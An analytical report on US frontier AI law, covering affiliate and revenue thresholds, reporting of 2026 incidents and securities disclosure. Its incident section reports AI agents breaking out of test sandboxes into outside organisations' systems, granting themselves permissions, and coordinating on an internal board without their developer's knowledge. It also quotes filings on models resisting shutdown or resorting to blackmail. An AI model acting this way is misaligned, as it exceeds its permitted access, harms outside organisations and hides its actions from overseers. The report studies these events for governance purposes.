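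Even the longer list covers only ownership. It leaves out loans, board observers, veto rights, hosting contracts and the conditions that investors attach to their money. It also omits sister companies and a trust that elects most of the directors but owns almost no stock. State officials could fill many of these gaps, because the statement must contain all the information they require. For example, they could ask who can appoint directors or withdraw computing capacity. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

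### A worked example

Suppose laboratory L has revenue of $120 million and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Parent P owns 73 percent of L and has $4 billion in revenue of its own. Cloud firm C owns the other 27 percent and hosts the training.

L is a frontier developer because it used three times the state's threshold for computing power. Its own revenue would leave it in the lower tier, but adding P's brings the total to $4.12 billion and makes L a large frontier developer. L must therefore produce the safety framework, the model reports and the confidential summaries of internal use. P and C do not have to report anything unless a regulator can show that one of them also trained the model or initiated its training.

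Now suppose that P sells its shares to many small investors, L's revenue grows to 450 million dollars, and C keeps its 27 percent stake. If that stake and the hosting contract do not give C control of L, L has no affiliate whose revenue counts and falls 50 million dollars short of the upper tier, even if C earns 300 billion dollars a year. If they do give C control, all of C's revenue counts and L is a large developer again. L's status therefore depends entirely on the meaning of "control", which the laws do not define.

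| Law | L belongs to P | L is independent and C does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| California | L has the duties of a large developer; P and C have none | L publishes a basic report for each model and reports incidents; C has no duty |
| New York | As in California, plus an ownership statement from L | As in California |
| Illinois | As in New York, plus a yearly audit of L from 2028 | As in California |
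| European Union | L or P has the full duties, depending on who markets the model under its own name | L has the full duties if it markets the model under its own name |

The independent L also escapes the civil penalties for reporting failures, which in all three states apply only to large developers. It could stay in the lower tier even while growing quickly, because the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If L earned 450 million dollars in 2027 and 900 million in 2028, it would not count as a large developer until January 2029.

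### How the threshold rose to 500 million dollars

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047 of 2024, covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, regardless of the developer's revenue. Governor Newsom vetoed it, objecting that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as those it covered.

SB 53 originally set the revenue threshold for large developers at $100 million. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers raised it to $500 million as one of several changes "to address opposition concerns". They also dropped independent audits that were due to begin in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed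 the bill, and other business groups wanted amendments. Anthropic supported it. The higher threshold seems to have come from bargaining rather than an estimate of the revenue at which a developer becomes dangerous. At the original threshold, L would have been a large developer in both versions of the example, even without counting P's revenue.

New York's RAISE Act first covered a company that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. An amendment replaced the spending test with one based on revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes this change as a narrowing of the law.

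The independent L, for example, would need about 208 million chip-hours for its training run if each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At 2 dollars an hour, the run would cost roughly 417 million dollars, which would have made L a large developer under the first version of the law but does not under the amended law. A laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell yet would also stay in the lower tier, unless its affiliates had enough revenue.

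From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update three definitions, including "large frontier developer", which should apply to "well-resourced" developers. A test based on spending or capital would fit that description. "Affiliate" is not one of the three, and only the legislature can change any of them.

### Regulating companies instead of models

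*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes a more thorough alternative, in which a company's characteristics determine whether the law applies to it. For example, the law might cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. Regulators could still set some rules for particular models, but they would consider the developer's activities as a whole.

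They argue in part that training compute is a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. It performed better with more computing power at the time of use, which a training threshold does not count. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

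Compute is also hard to count. Regulators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs and the computing used to generate artificial training data. They would face a harder decision if a covered model discovered a more efficient design and the developer used it to train a much cheaper successor. States might reach different answers, and developers would have an incentive to stay just under the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) similarly warns that if developers may leave out discarded branches and repeated computations, they can keep substantial parts of their work away from oversight.

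The argument most relevant to corporate groups is that some risks do not come from any single model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention how companies handle secret algorithms and the danger of an insider sabotaging safety systems. A company can manage these badly even if each of its model reports is accurate. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to finance and insurance, where American law has long regulated the firms themselves because their risky products change quickly.

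A rule about companies has to specify which company it covers. L might employ the researchers while its parent, P, pays for the chips and another of P's subsidiaries signs the cloud contract. If the law measured each company's spending separately, all three could stay below the threshold. Adding affiliates' spending together would prevent this, but only while the companies remain under common control. P could sell most of its shares in L and keep its influence through an exclusive licence and a supply contract, and a spending threshold alone would not address that arrangement.

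Few groups would sell control of a laboratory to avoid today's duties, because doing so would cost far more than preparing quarterly summaries or paying a $1 million penalty. They would be more tempted if the law began to restrict releases or impose heavy liability. Distillation, in which a company trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, is a cheaper way to avoid the duties. The first version of New York's law covered some distilled models with computing costs above $5 million, but the amended definition does not mention them. A sister company that had not trained a frontier model itself could probably release a distilled model without publishing a transparency report.

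A focus on large companies could also miss dangerous models from small ones. Caputo (2025) explained that regulators could concentrate on big firms because governments could track the resources needed for the first and largest stage of training, but saw increasing evidence that this approach to training was ending. If scale matters less, a spending threshold could fail for the same reason as a compute threshold. In SB 53, the legislature found that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. A spending threshold could also cover too many companies, since a company may spend heavily on AI for advertising or driverless cars without training anything close to a frontier model.

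These objections favour a combined test over one based on spending alone. The state laws already have a crude version, which uses compute to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide which of them belong in the upper tier. Replacing revenue with spending would bring the independent L into that tier, but P and C would not have to report anything unless they were given duties of their own. Similarly, the industry self-regulatory body described in Lawfare would bind all frontier developers, but its founders would still have to decide whether a laboratory's parent must join.

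### Untested questions

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on California's definition of an affiliate, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force. The meaning of control and the method for adding up a group's revenue are both undecided. Suppose two affiliates each report 300 million dollars, but 150 million of one's revenue comes from sales to the other. Their gross revenues add up to 600 million dollars, while consolidated accounts would show 450 million. The laws refer to "gross revenues", which favours the higher figure but does not settle the matter.

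It is also unclear whose knowledge of an incident starts the reporting period. In California, the developer has 15 days from when it discovers the incident. If the parent company's security staff find out first and don't tell anyone at the developer, the developer could argue that the period has not begun.

Courts may take years to define control, because only the state attorneys general can sue for violations of the reporting rules. New York's new office could define it sooner by regulation.

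Investors are likely to want answers before then. National Law Review advises those considering deals with companies that may be frontier developers to check whether the company is covered, how it has implemented its framework and whether it is ready for an audit. Investors may learn a lot from these checks, but the state laws do not require them to report any of it to a regulator.

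## What did the AI incidents of 2026 show about who reports, and when?

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves using software tools) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside organisations' computer systems during tests run by the companies or their contractors. In most cases the developer disclosed the incident publicly within about ten days of learning what had happened, but some developers took months to find out. Google and OpenAI each knew of one case for more than a month before it became public. Probably no American AI law required any of the four companies to report these incidents.

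### The incidents and their dates

| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Became public | Days from event to publication | Days from developer's knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) | 5; 10 | 1 |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 | At least 43 |
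| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 | 6 |
| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unclear | 29 July | 4 August | Unclear | 6 |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unclear | Late July | 5 August | Unclear | 5 to 9 |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | 18 September | 110 to 140 | 49 to 53 |

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, after the company had itself noticed the attack and told law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible. According to the chronology in Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day, apparently to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. By 19 July OpenAI was investigating a break-out from its own test environment. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, learned that Hugging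 Face already had, and realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a day-by-day account based on them. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the breach in Australian time. Press reports put the delay at 84 days because they combine the American date of the breach, 18 June, with the Australian date of the email.

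Irregular, a startup that runs security tests for AI developers, was the contractor in the other four cases. Its test environment gave models internet access they were not supposed to have. Anthropic said in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither it nor Irregular had known this until Anthropic searched its old test records. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it told the affected developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. The table therefore gives 27 to 31 July as the assumed period in which Irregular told Meta and Google.

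Six cases are too few to establish how the industry behaves, and most of the dates come from the companies themselves. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warned after the first two disclosures that they did not establish an industry pattern. The table also omits any incidents that companies did not disclose and nobody leaked or discovered. Meta's case came out through unnamed sources who spoke to Mann for *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, and Google confirmed its own only after a Wall Street Journal report. On 4 September, a group of outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki, and OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed this, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported.

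### Not noticing, not telling and not having to tell

Much of the delay came before the developers knew about the incidents. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, and Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest incident. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. A reporting duty can shorten this part of the delay only if it also requires developers to look for incidents. Anthropic conceded that monitoring its test logs in real time and checking internet access before the tests began would have helped.

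The disclosures about Hugging Face prompted both companies to review old records, which is how they found these incidents. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement of 21 July and found all three incidents by the following day. It told Irregular, which informed OpenAI on 29 July of a similar case involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI's wider review after the July attack uncovered the Medicare breach. Hugging Face's brief notice, published before anyone knew who was responsible, therefore helped to expose several incidents that Hugging Face knew nothing about. This is a good reason to send incident notices to other developers as well as to regulators.

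OpenAI handled the Medicare breach badly even after finding it. It took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It emailed an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had acknowledged that the company's protocols "were not up to scratch here" (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*).

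The Australian government caused some of the remaining delay. Services Australia took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and the prime minister's office heard only on 19 September. The agency's head of information security also told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim may want to delay publication to allow time for repairs, or simply because it fears bad publicity.

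Google's silence is harder to classify, because it says it notified authorities and made sure that the three affected organisations knew. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, with the model stopping by itself in each case. But one of Anthropic's models also stopped when it identified its target as real, and Anthropic published that incident within a week of finding it. No rule specifies what the companies must publish, so it is unsurprising that they made opposite decisions on similar facts.

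Of the three state AI laws, only California's was in force in 2026, and only its deception category covers incidents that cause no harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied that category's conditions to the Hugging Face attack. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke deception. They were more doubtful that the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, because it injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

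They were writing in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had concealed anything. In August OpenAI's researchers said that the models had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge (Fortune, 2026). This strengthens the argument that the models used deception but does not settle the question of catastrophic risk. The definition also has a practical defect, because a developer may have to complete much of its investigation before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

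The other cases fit California's definition less well. Anthropic's models mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise, which is hard to call deception. Officials briefing the Australian minister wrote that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications, although a taskforce was later to consider whether anyone had committed an offence.

More general American laws cover only some incidents, as the broadcaster CNA explained in September. Listed companies must disclose cyber incidents that are material to investors, and every state requires notice when certain personal information leaks. One of Anthropic's models reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and Anthropic did not say whether any of it was personal. Developers may also have reported some of the breaches under the EU Code of Practice, but outsiders cannot easily tell because those reports are confidential.

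If California's 15-day limit had applied to all six cases, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. Google would have had to report by 15 August at the latest, 34 days before it confirmed its incidents publicly. In the other four cases, the developer published within 15 days. But reports under the law would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the organisations whose systems the agents had entered.

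On 16 September, OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents, along with six new incident reports, including one about an incident from October 2025. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", as ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have been one of them. For cases that affect outsiders, it promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible".

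The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known of it for at least five weeks. Two days later a member of the Australian minister's staff, who had read about the deadlines in the press, asked whether they applied to the breach and whether OpenAI would announce it.

### Could someone else have reported sooner?

Irregular is the clearest example in these cases of a partner that knew something no single developer did. It worked for at least four competitors and, once it knew of the fault, could see that the same problem affected all of them, while each developer could describe only its own models. If Irregular had been required to tell a regulator within 15 days of 27 July, officials would have known the full extent of the problem by 11 August, more than five weeks before the public learned of Google's part in it. The duty would have made no difference in April or May, because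 Irregular did not know of the fault then either.

Irregular revealed little when it could choose what to publish. Its August postmortem gave neither dates nor a total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Irregular argued that the cases OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed came from "a single evaluation scenario" and so were not materially separate. But Anthropic had written that each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. A regulator could usefully have asked about this discrepancy, though opponents of wider reporting duties complain that regulators would have to reconcile conflicting accounts.

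The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, had a comparable problem in the same week and was much more forthcoming. It noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI's account of 4 August (2026). It found 19 unsanctioned actions, two of them by an OpenAI model. The institute named the models, gave the times of detection and committed to an independent review, but it took six days to tell OpenAI. A testing firm that depends on developers for its income has more reason to stay quiet than a public institute does. With a legal duty to report, it could tell customers who prefer silence that it has no choice. The duty should probably be light, since developers need outside testers and there are few of them.

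Requiring victims to report would have added little. Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems and published within five days, apparently without needing to be compelled. Services Australia and the two organisations that Anthropic reached could not have reported breaches they had not noticed.

Hosts may see isolated signs without understanding them. The Python Package Index, a public software library, automatically removed a malicious file about an hour after one of Anthropic's models uploaded it. Its operators had no obvious way to know that the file came from a test at an AI laboratory. Neither Anthropic's July account nor OpenAI's first account (2026) mentions a cloud host noticing anything.

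The incidents provide almost no evidence about parent companies, partly because neither Anthropic nor Meta has one. At Google, the vice-president of security engineering explained the incidents, so people outside the laboratory knew about them, but it is unclear whether they knew before the laboratory did. Anyone arguing for a duty on parent companies will have to rely on their control of budgets and priorities, because no parent is known to have had the facts before the developer in any of these cases.

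### Annual reports and incident notices

An annual report is far too slow for reporting incidents. If developers had to report on 2026 by 31 March 2027, the public would learn of the Medicare breach 285 days after it happened, nearly three times the actual delay. An organisation that has been broken into needs to know within hours or days, while it can still change its passwords and close the security gap.

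Notices issued quickly are usually incomplete and sometimes wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face followed its first notice with a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then on 30 July corrected its account of which outside parties were involved. OpenAI's update of 28 July consisted of seven bullet points. Its 37-page technical report came out on 26 August, 36 days after the company first admitted responsibility.

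The independent research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period ended a week before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so they were not asked to judge how quickly the company traced the attack or told anyone.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that, where a fuller notice would interfere with the response to an incident, companies should be required to give a simple notice at first and a thorough report once they have dealt with the incident. They also favour periodic reporting on models that are not yet public, partly because it would not push companies to rush their assessments before a release.

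Periodic reports could also have been useful before the incidents. If every large developer had to name its outside testers and state who checks that their test environments are secure, a regulator reading four such reports would have seen Irregular named in all of them. It could then have asked who was checking Irregular. The regulator would have known that one firm's mistake could affect four developers at once, though it would not have learned of the faulty set-up.

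Periodic reports can also show how common a problem is, which individual notices cannot. OpenAI cautioned against reading its six reports as a measure of how often its models misbehave. A yearly count of tests run, records reviewed and incidents found would come closer to measuring that. Anthropic has already published similar figures for its July review, in which it found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

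## What must the group tell its investors and insurers?

A company with publicly traded shares must tell investors about risks that could materially affect its finances, including risks in its subsidiaries. When it buys insurance, it must also give the insurer truthful information about the risks it wants covered. These duties apply to many firms that the AI laws don't cover. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Nvidia report to American investors, and SpaceX and Anthropic began doing so in 2026. But both duties are about money that shareholders or insurers could lose, so a company can fulfil them while disclosing little about harm to anyone else.

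### What counts as material

The Supreme Court defined "material" in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a document sent to shareholders before a vote. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote, even if it would not change their vote.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same test to people buying and selling shares and dealt with events that might never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger negotiations that were under way. The Court told judges to weigh the probability of such an event against its likely size "in light of the totality of the company activity".

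Suppose a developer worth 10 billion dollars learns of a one in ten chance that a regulator will order its main model off the market, which would cost it 4 billion dollars. The expected loss is 400 million dollars, or 4 percent of the company's value, and its shareholders would surely want to know. If the developer instead belongs to a group worth 2 trillion dollars, the same expected loss is only 0.02 percent of the group's value, and the parent might reasonably decide that the information is not material to its own shareholders.

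Courts do not use a fixed percentage to decide what is material, and a small sum can be material if, for example, it conceals a crime. Still, the test gives a large parent much more room than a small developer to stay silent about the same danger.

### What listed companies file

A company first makes disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets, in the registration document for its share sale. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft. It published the document on 26 October, so SEC staff could study its risks for almost five months before investors saw them. Once listed, a company files an annual report (Form 10-K), quarterly reports and a short notice (Form 8-K) after certain important events.

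The annual report must describe the main factors that make the shares risky. In a separate discussion of its results, management must cover known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect. A developer whose computing bills were growing faster than its revenue would have to explain this trend in that discussion, even if it had already listed "computing costs" among its risks.

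Shareholders can sue a company that describes a risk as hypothetical after it has come true. In 2018 Google found that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Google's parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over what it had told them about its subsidiary's risks, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

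The SEC has had a faster rule for cyberattacks since 2023. A company must file an 8-K within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must not delay that decision unreasonably. The rule covers unauthorised activity that endangers the company's own systems or data, including systems it rents from a cloud firm. It does not obviously cover a company whose model breaks into somebody else's systems. Alphabet therefore probably had nothing to report under this rule when Google's model broke into the systems of three outside organisations during tests, however serious the break-ins were for those organisations.

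Investors have limited recourse when a company fails to disclose a risk. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), a subsidiary of Macquarie Infrastructure stored a type of fuel oil, and new international shipping rules were about to reduce demand for it. The parent did not discuss the rules, and its shares fell about 41 percent when it revealed that the subsidiary had lost business. Investors argued that the expected fall in demand was a known trend that the company had to disclose. The Supreme Court held unanimously that a "pure omission" is not enough for a suit under the rule against misleading statements. Investors must identify a statement by the company that the omission made misleading.

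This gives a parent a reason to be vague. If it writes nothing about its laboratory's safety testing, investors will struggle to sue. If it calls the testing thorough while knowing that it isn't, they have a case. The SEC can still penalise a company for leaving out required information, and people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over required facts missing from the registration document. Anthropic is therefore more exposed for an omission in its S-1 than it would be for the same omission in a later annual report. (A safe harbour protects some forecasts by listed companies, though not in an initial public offering.)

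### How a laboratory appears in group accounts

What investors see of an AI developer depends on the type of stake that the reporting company holds.

| Reporting company's position | Usual accounting treatment | What its investors see |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the laboratory | Adds all the laboratory's revenue, costs and debts to its own | Totals for the whole group |
| Has significant influence, usually with 20 to 50 percent of the votes | Equity method: records its share of the laboratory's profit or loss | Often a single line |
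| Holds a smaller or non-voting stake | Usually records changes in the stake's estimated value | A gain or loss on investments |
| Only hosts or supplies it | Records sales as they occur | Revenue, and any customer providing 10 percent or more of it |

In the earlier example, parent P owned 73 percent of laboratory L, and cloud firm C owned the other 27 percent and hosted L's training. If L lost 200 million dollars in a year, P's accounts would include the whole loss and then attribute 54 million of it to C as the minority owner. C would probably record its 54 million dollar share of the loss under the equity method. Investors could not learn from either figure whether L had cut its safety budget.

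Consolidated accounts also hide the computing a laboratory buys from its parent, information that would help outsiders judge the laboratory. When a parent sells computing to its own subsidiary, the sale and the cost cancel out in the group's accounts. Google DeepMind's use of Google's data centres therefore does not appear separately in those accounts, whereas Anthropic's contract with Google appears in Anthropic's accounts because the two are separate companies.

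Related-party rules fill part of this gap. A company must describe material dealings with its affiliates, major owners and the companies it accounts for under the equity method, so C would have to disclose a large hosting contract with L. The customer rule is less informative, because a company may report that one customer provided 40 percent of its revenue without naming that customer. The rule is also based on past sales, so a host could sign a large contract with a developer years before that developer reached 10 percent of the host's revenue.

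### What parents, investors and hosts have reported

In its annual report for the year to June 2025, Microsoft told investors that it used the equity method to account for its investment in OpenAI. In the next quarter, its share of OpenAI's losses reduced its net income by $3.1 billion. OpenAI published no accounts, so outsiders used Microsoft's figure to estimate that OpenAI had lost nearly $12 billion that quarter. In January 2026, Microsoft added that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent of the $625 billion that commercial customers had contracted to pay it in future. Microsoft disclosed this for financial reasons, but it also helps outsiders judge how freely Microsoft could refuse to serve OpenAI on safety grounds.

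Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of 9.5 billion dollars on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. At the November 2026 offer price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were each worth over 100 billion dollars, according to The Tech Portal. Anthropic had a net loss of 104 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026, mainly because of a non-cash charge on its convertible notes. Mowshowitz gave the same explanation for the first-half loss, which was that the notes Anthropic owed rose in value along with the company. Amazon's and Anthropic's accounts closely followed Anthropic's share value, and they do not measure how safe its models are.

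Alphabet has sometimes disclosed less about its investments. In early 2025 it reported an 8 billion dollar gain on an unnamed private company, which press reports identified as SpaceX. CoreWeave, a cloud firm that specialises in AI, disclosed more because it had to produce a prospectus. In March 2025 it reported that Microsoft had provided 62 percent of its 2024 revenue and that OpenAI had signed a contract worth up to 11.9 billion dollars.

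SpaceX raised 75 billion dollars when it listed in June 2026, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its investors also depend on Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business up to 120.5 billion dollars for computing over terms running into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Payments should reach about 3.1 billion dollars a month from December, or about 37 billion a year. SpaceX would have to report Anthropic as a major customer unless its own annual revenue exceeded 370 billion dollars, because the reporting threshold is 10 percent of revenue.

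SpaceX therefore has one frontier developer inside its group and another, Anthropic, using its machines. It must tell investors if losing Anthropic's business would be material, but securities law does not require it to disclose whether its engineers have noticed anything worrying about Anthropic's training runs.

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, an opinion piece from September 2026, says OpenAI was also working with the law firms Cooley and Wachtell to prepare to go public. An offering would require OpenAI to publish its own accounts and risk factors, so outsiders would no longer have to infer them from Microsoft's.

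### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1 is the fullest test so far of how much securities law can make a frontier developer disclose. Its risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company wrote that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which Nolan (2026) highlighted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that people might use them to build weapons.

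Some passages in Anthropic's disclosure to investors are specific. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes its statement that models had been seen "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions, granting themselves permissions they had not been given". Anthropic also told investors that using AI to build new AI could reproduce flaws in later models and leave too little time to evaluate them. Mowshowitz found that the same document treats this self-improvement as central to the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors could see from this how commercial pressure might affect safety, which a report on a single model would not necessarily explain.

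The S-1 also contained facts that no state AI law requires a developer to publish, evidently because investors might otherwise sue. These include the compute contracts and the voting arrangements. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the filing also disclosed an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission.

Anthropic wrote its S-1 for people deciding whether to buy shares. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand, business and financial results. That is the right consequence to describe to shareholders, but an odd one to put first for anyone else. Mowshowitz thought the company had mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated AI alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and played down the danger. *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends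 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) argued that AI companies should publish a second prospectus about the risks to the public.

### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. If a company worth $50 billion has a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster that costs society $500 billion, the expected cost to society is $500 million. The expected cost to shareholders is at most $50 million, even if the courts make the company pay everything it has. That is 0.1 percent of the company's value, which is probably not material on its own.

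Shareholders of large companies can bear more of the damage from a disaster than those of small companies, but any given disaster matters less to them. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so even a certain loss of $1 billion, California's threshold for catastrophic damage, would have been less than 0.1 percent of the company's value. The companies with the most capable models can therefore be the ones where a catastrophic risk is least likely to be material to investors.

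If a model helped to kill 50 people, the company would face claims for damages, and governments might ban the model, customers might leave and the share price might collapse, all of which matter to investors. Anthropic apparently judged the danger important enough to disclose. But to judge the risk to investors, a company has to estimate how angry the public would be and how strictly regulators would respond, rather than how many people might die. A slow or untraceable harm, such as a model helping many criminals a little, could be severe without ever affecting the company's revenue.

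*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities*, a review by Allison-Hope, Beech and Bell for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, calls the investors' test "financial materiality". It contrasts this with "impact materiality", which concerns effects on people and the environment, and notes that the two often overlap because harm to others can hurt a business later. European sustainability standards use both tests, while American securities law requires only financial materiality.

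### How much companies disclose

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) reports a keyword search of more than 30,000 annual filings by American companies. The share of companies mentioning AI among their risk factors rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024. Over a quarter of all companies mentioned AI there but not in the description of their business, which suggests that many were warning about a technology they hardly sold or used.

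Companies may mention AI risk more often without giving better information. The average company's 2024 report had only 2.7 distinct sentences on AI risk. The researchers also read statements from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed American technology firms, and found that they mostly covered legal and competitive risks. Companies were increasingly discussing wider harms such as cyberattacks and fraud, but many statements were generic or gave no details of how the company was addressing the risk.

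Urgent notices, filed on Form 8-K, are even less informative about risk. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. A small language model classified the tone of those with usable text, labelling 4,952 (two thirds) positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. This is a rough measure, and a positive tone does not in itself make a notice about a new contract misleading.

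The firms that matter most to frontier AI made few of the filings in that sample: Amazon made 14, Meta 12, Nvidia 11, Microsoft 10 and Alphabet 9. An event has to be very large to be material to companies of their size, so a rule that requires notice only of material incidents would rarely oblige them to file.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, checked 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. The documents included websites and policies as well as annual reports. An AI model helped to find and classify passages, and people reviewed every classification. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged none of the risks. The researchers estimated that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 also acknowledged none.

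Most of these companies only use AI, and a mining company, for example, can reasonably leave rogue models out of its annual report. It is more troubling that only two of the 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the top 100 acknowledged misalignment, in which a system acts against human goals, while eleven acknowledged discrimination. None of the 100 companies acknowledged that competition might push developers to release unsafe systems, a risk that experts in a companion survey had ranked among the most severe. Across all 24 risks, expert ratings of severity had no clear relationship with how often companies acknowledged them.

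The study included only companies that were publicly traded in December 2025, so it left out OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of its documents were collected in January and February 2026, before the summer's break-ins and Anthropic's S-1, in which the company discussed both misalignment and competitive pressure. The low figures for developers might therefore be higher today.

Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the top 100 companies reported some step to reduce AI risk, and 68 acknowledged any particular risk. At least three companies therefore described precautions without naming a risk they were meant to reduce. Companies rarely gave enough detail for the researchers to match a precaution with a risk. A regulator trying to check whether a parent company had funded the right safeguards would have the same difficulty.

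Allison-Hope and colleagues found a similar pattern in the formal reports of 50 companies. Of these companies, 84 percent mentioned legal compliance and 80 percent mentioned cybersecurity. Only 20 percent discussed risks or opportunities from their suppliers' use of AI, and 6 percent discussed effects on national or global security. None of the reports disclosed the risks of specific AI models. A reader could have learned little from them about a partner's exposure to a particular laboratory.

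### A dedicated AI section in annual reports

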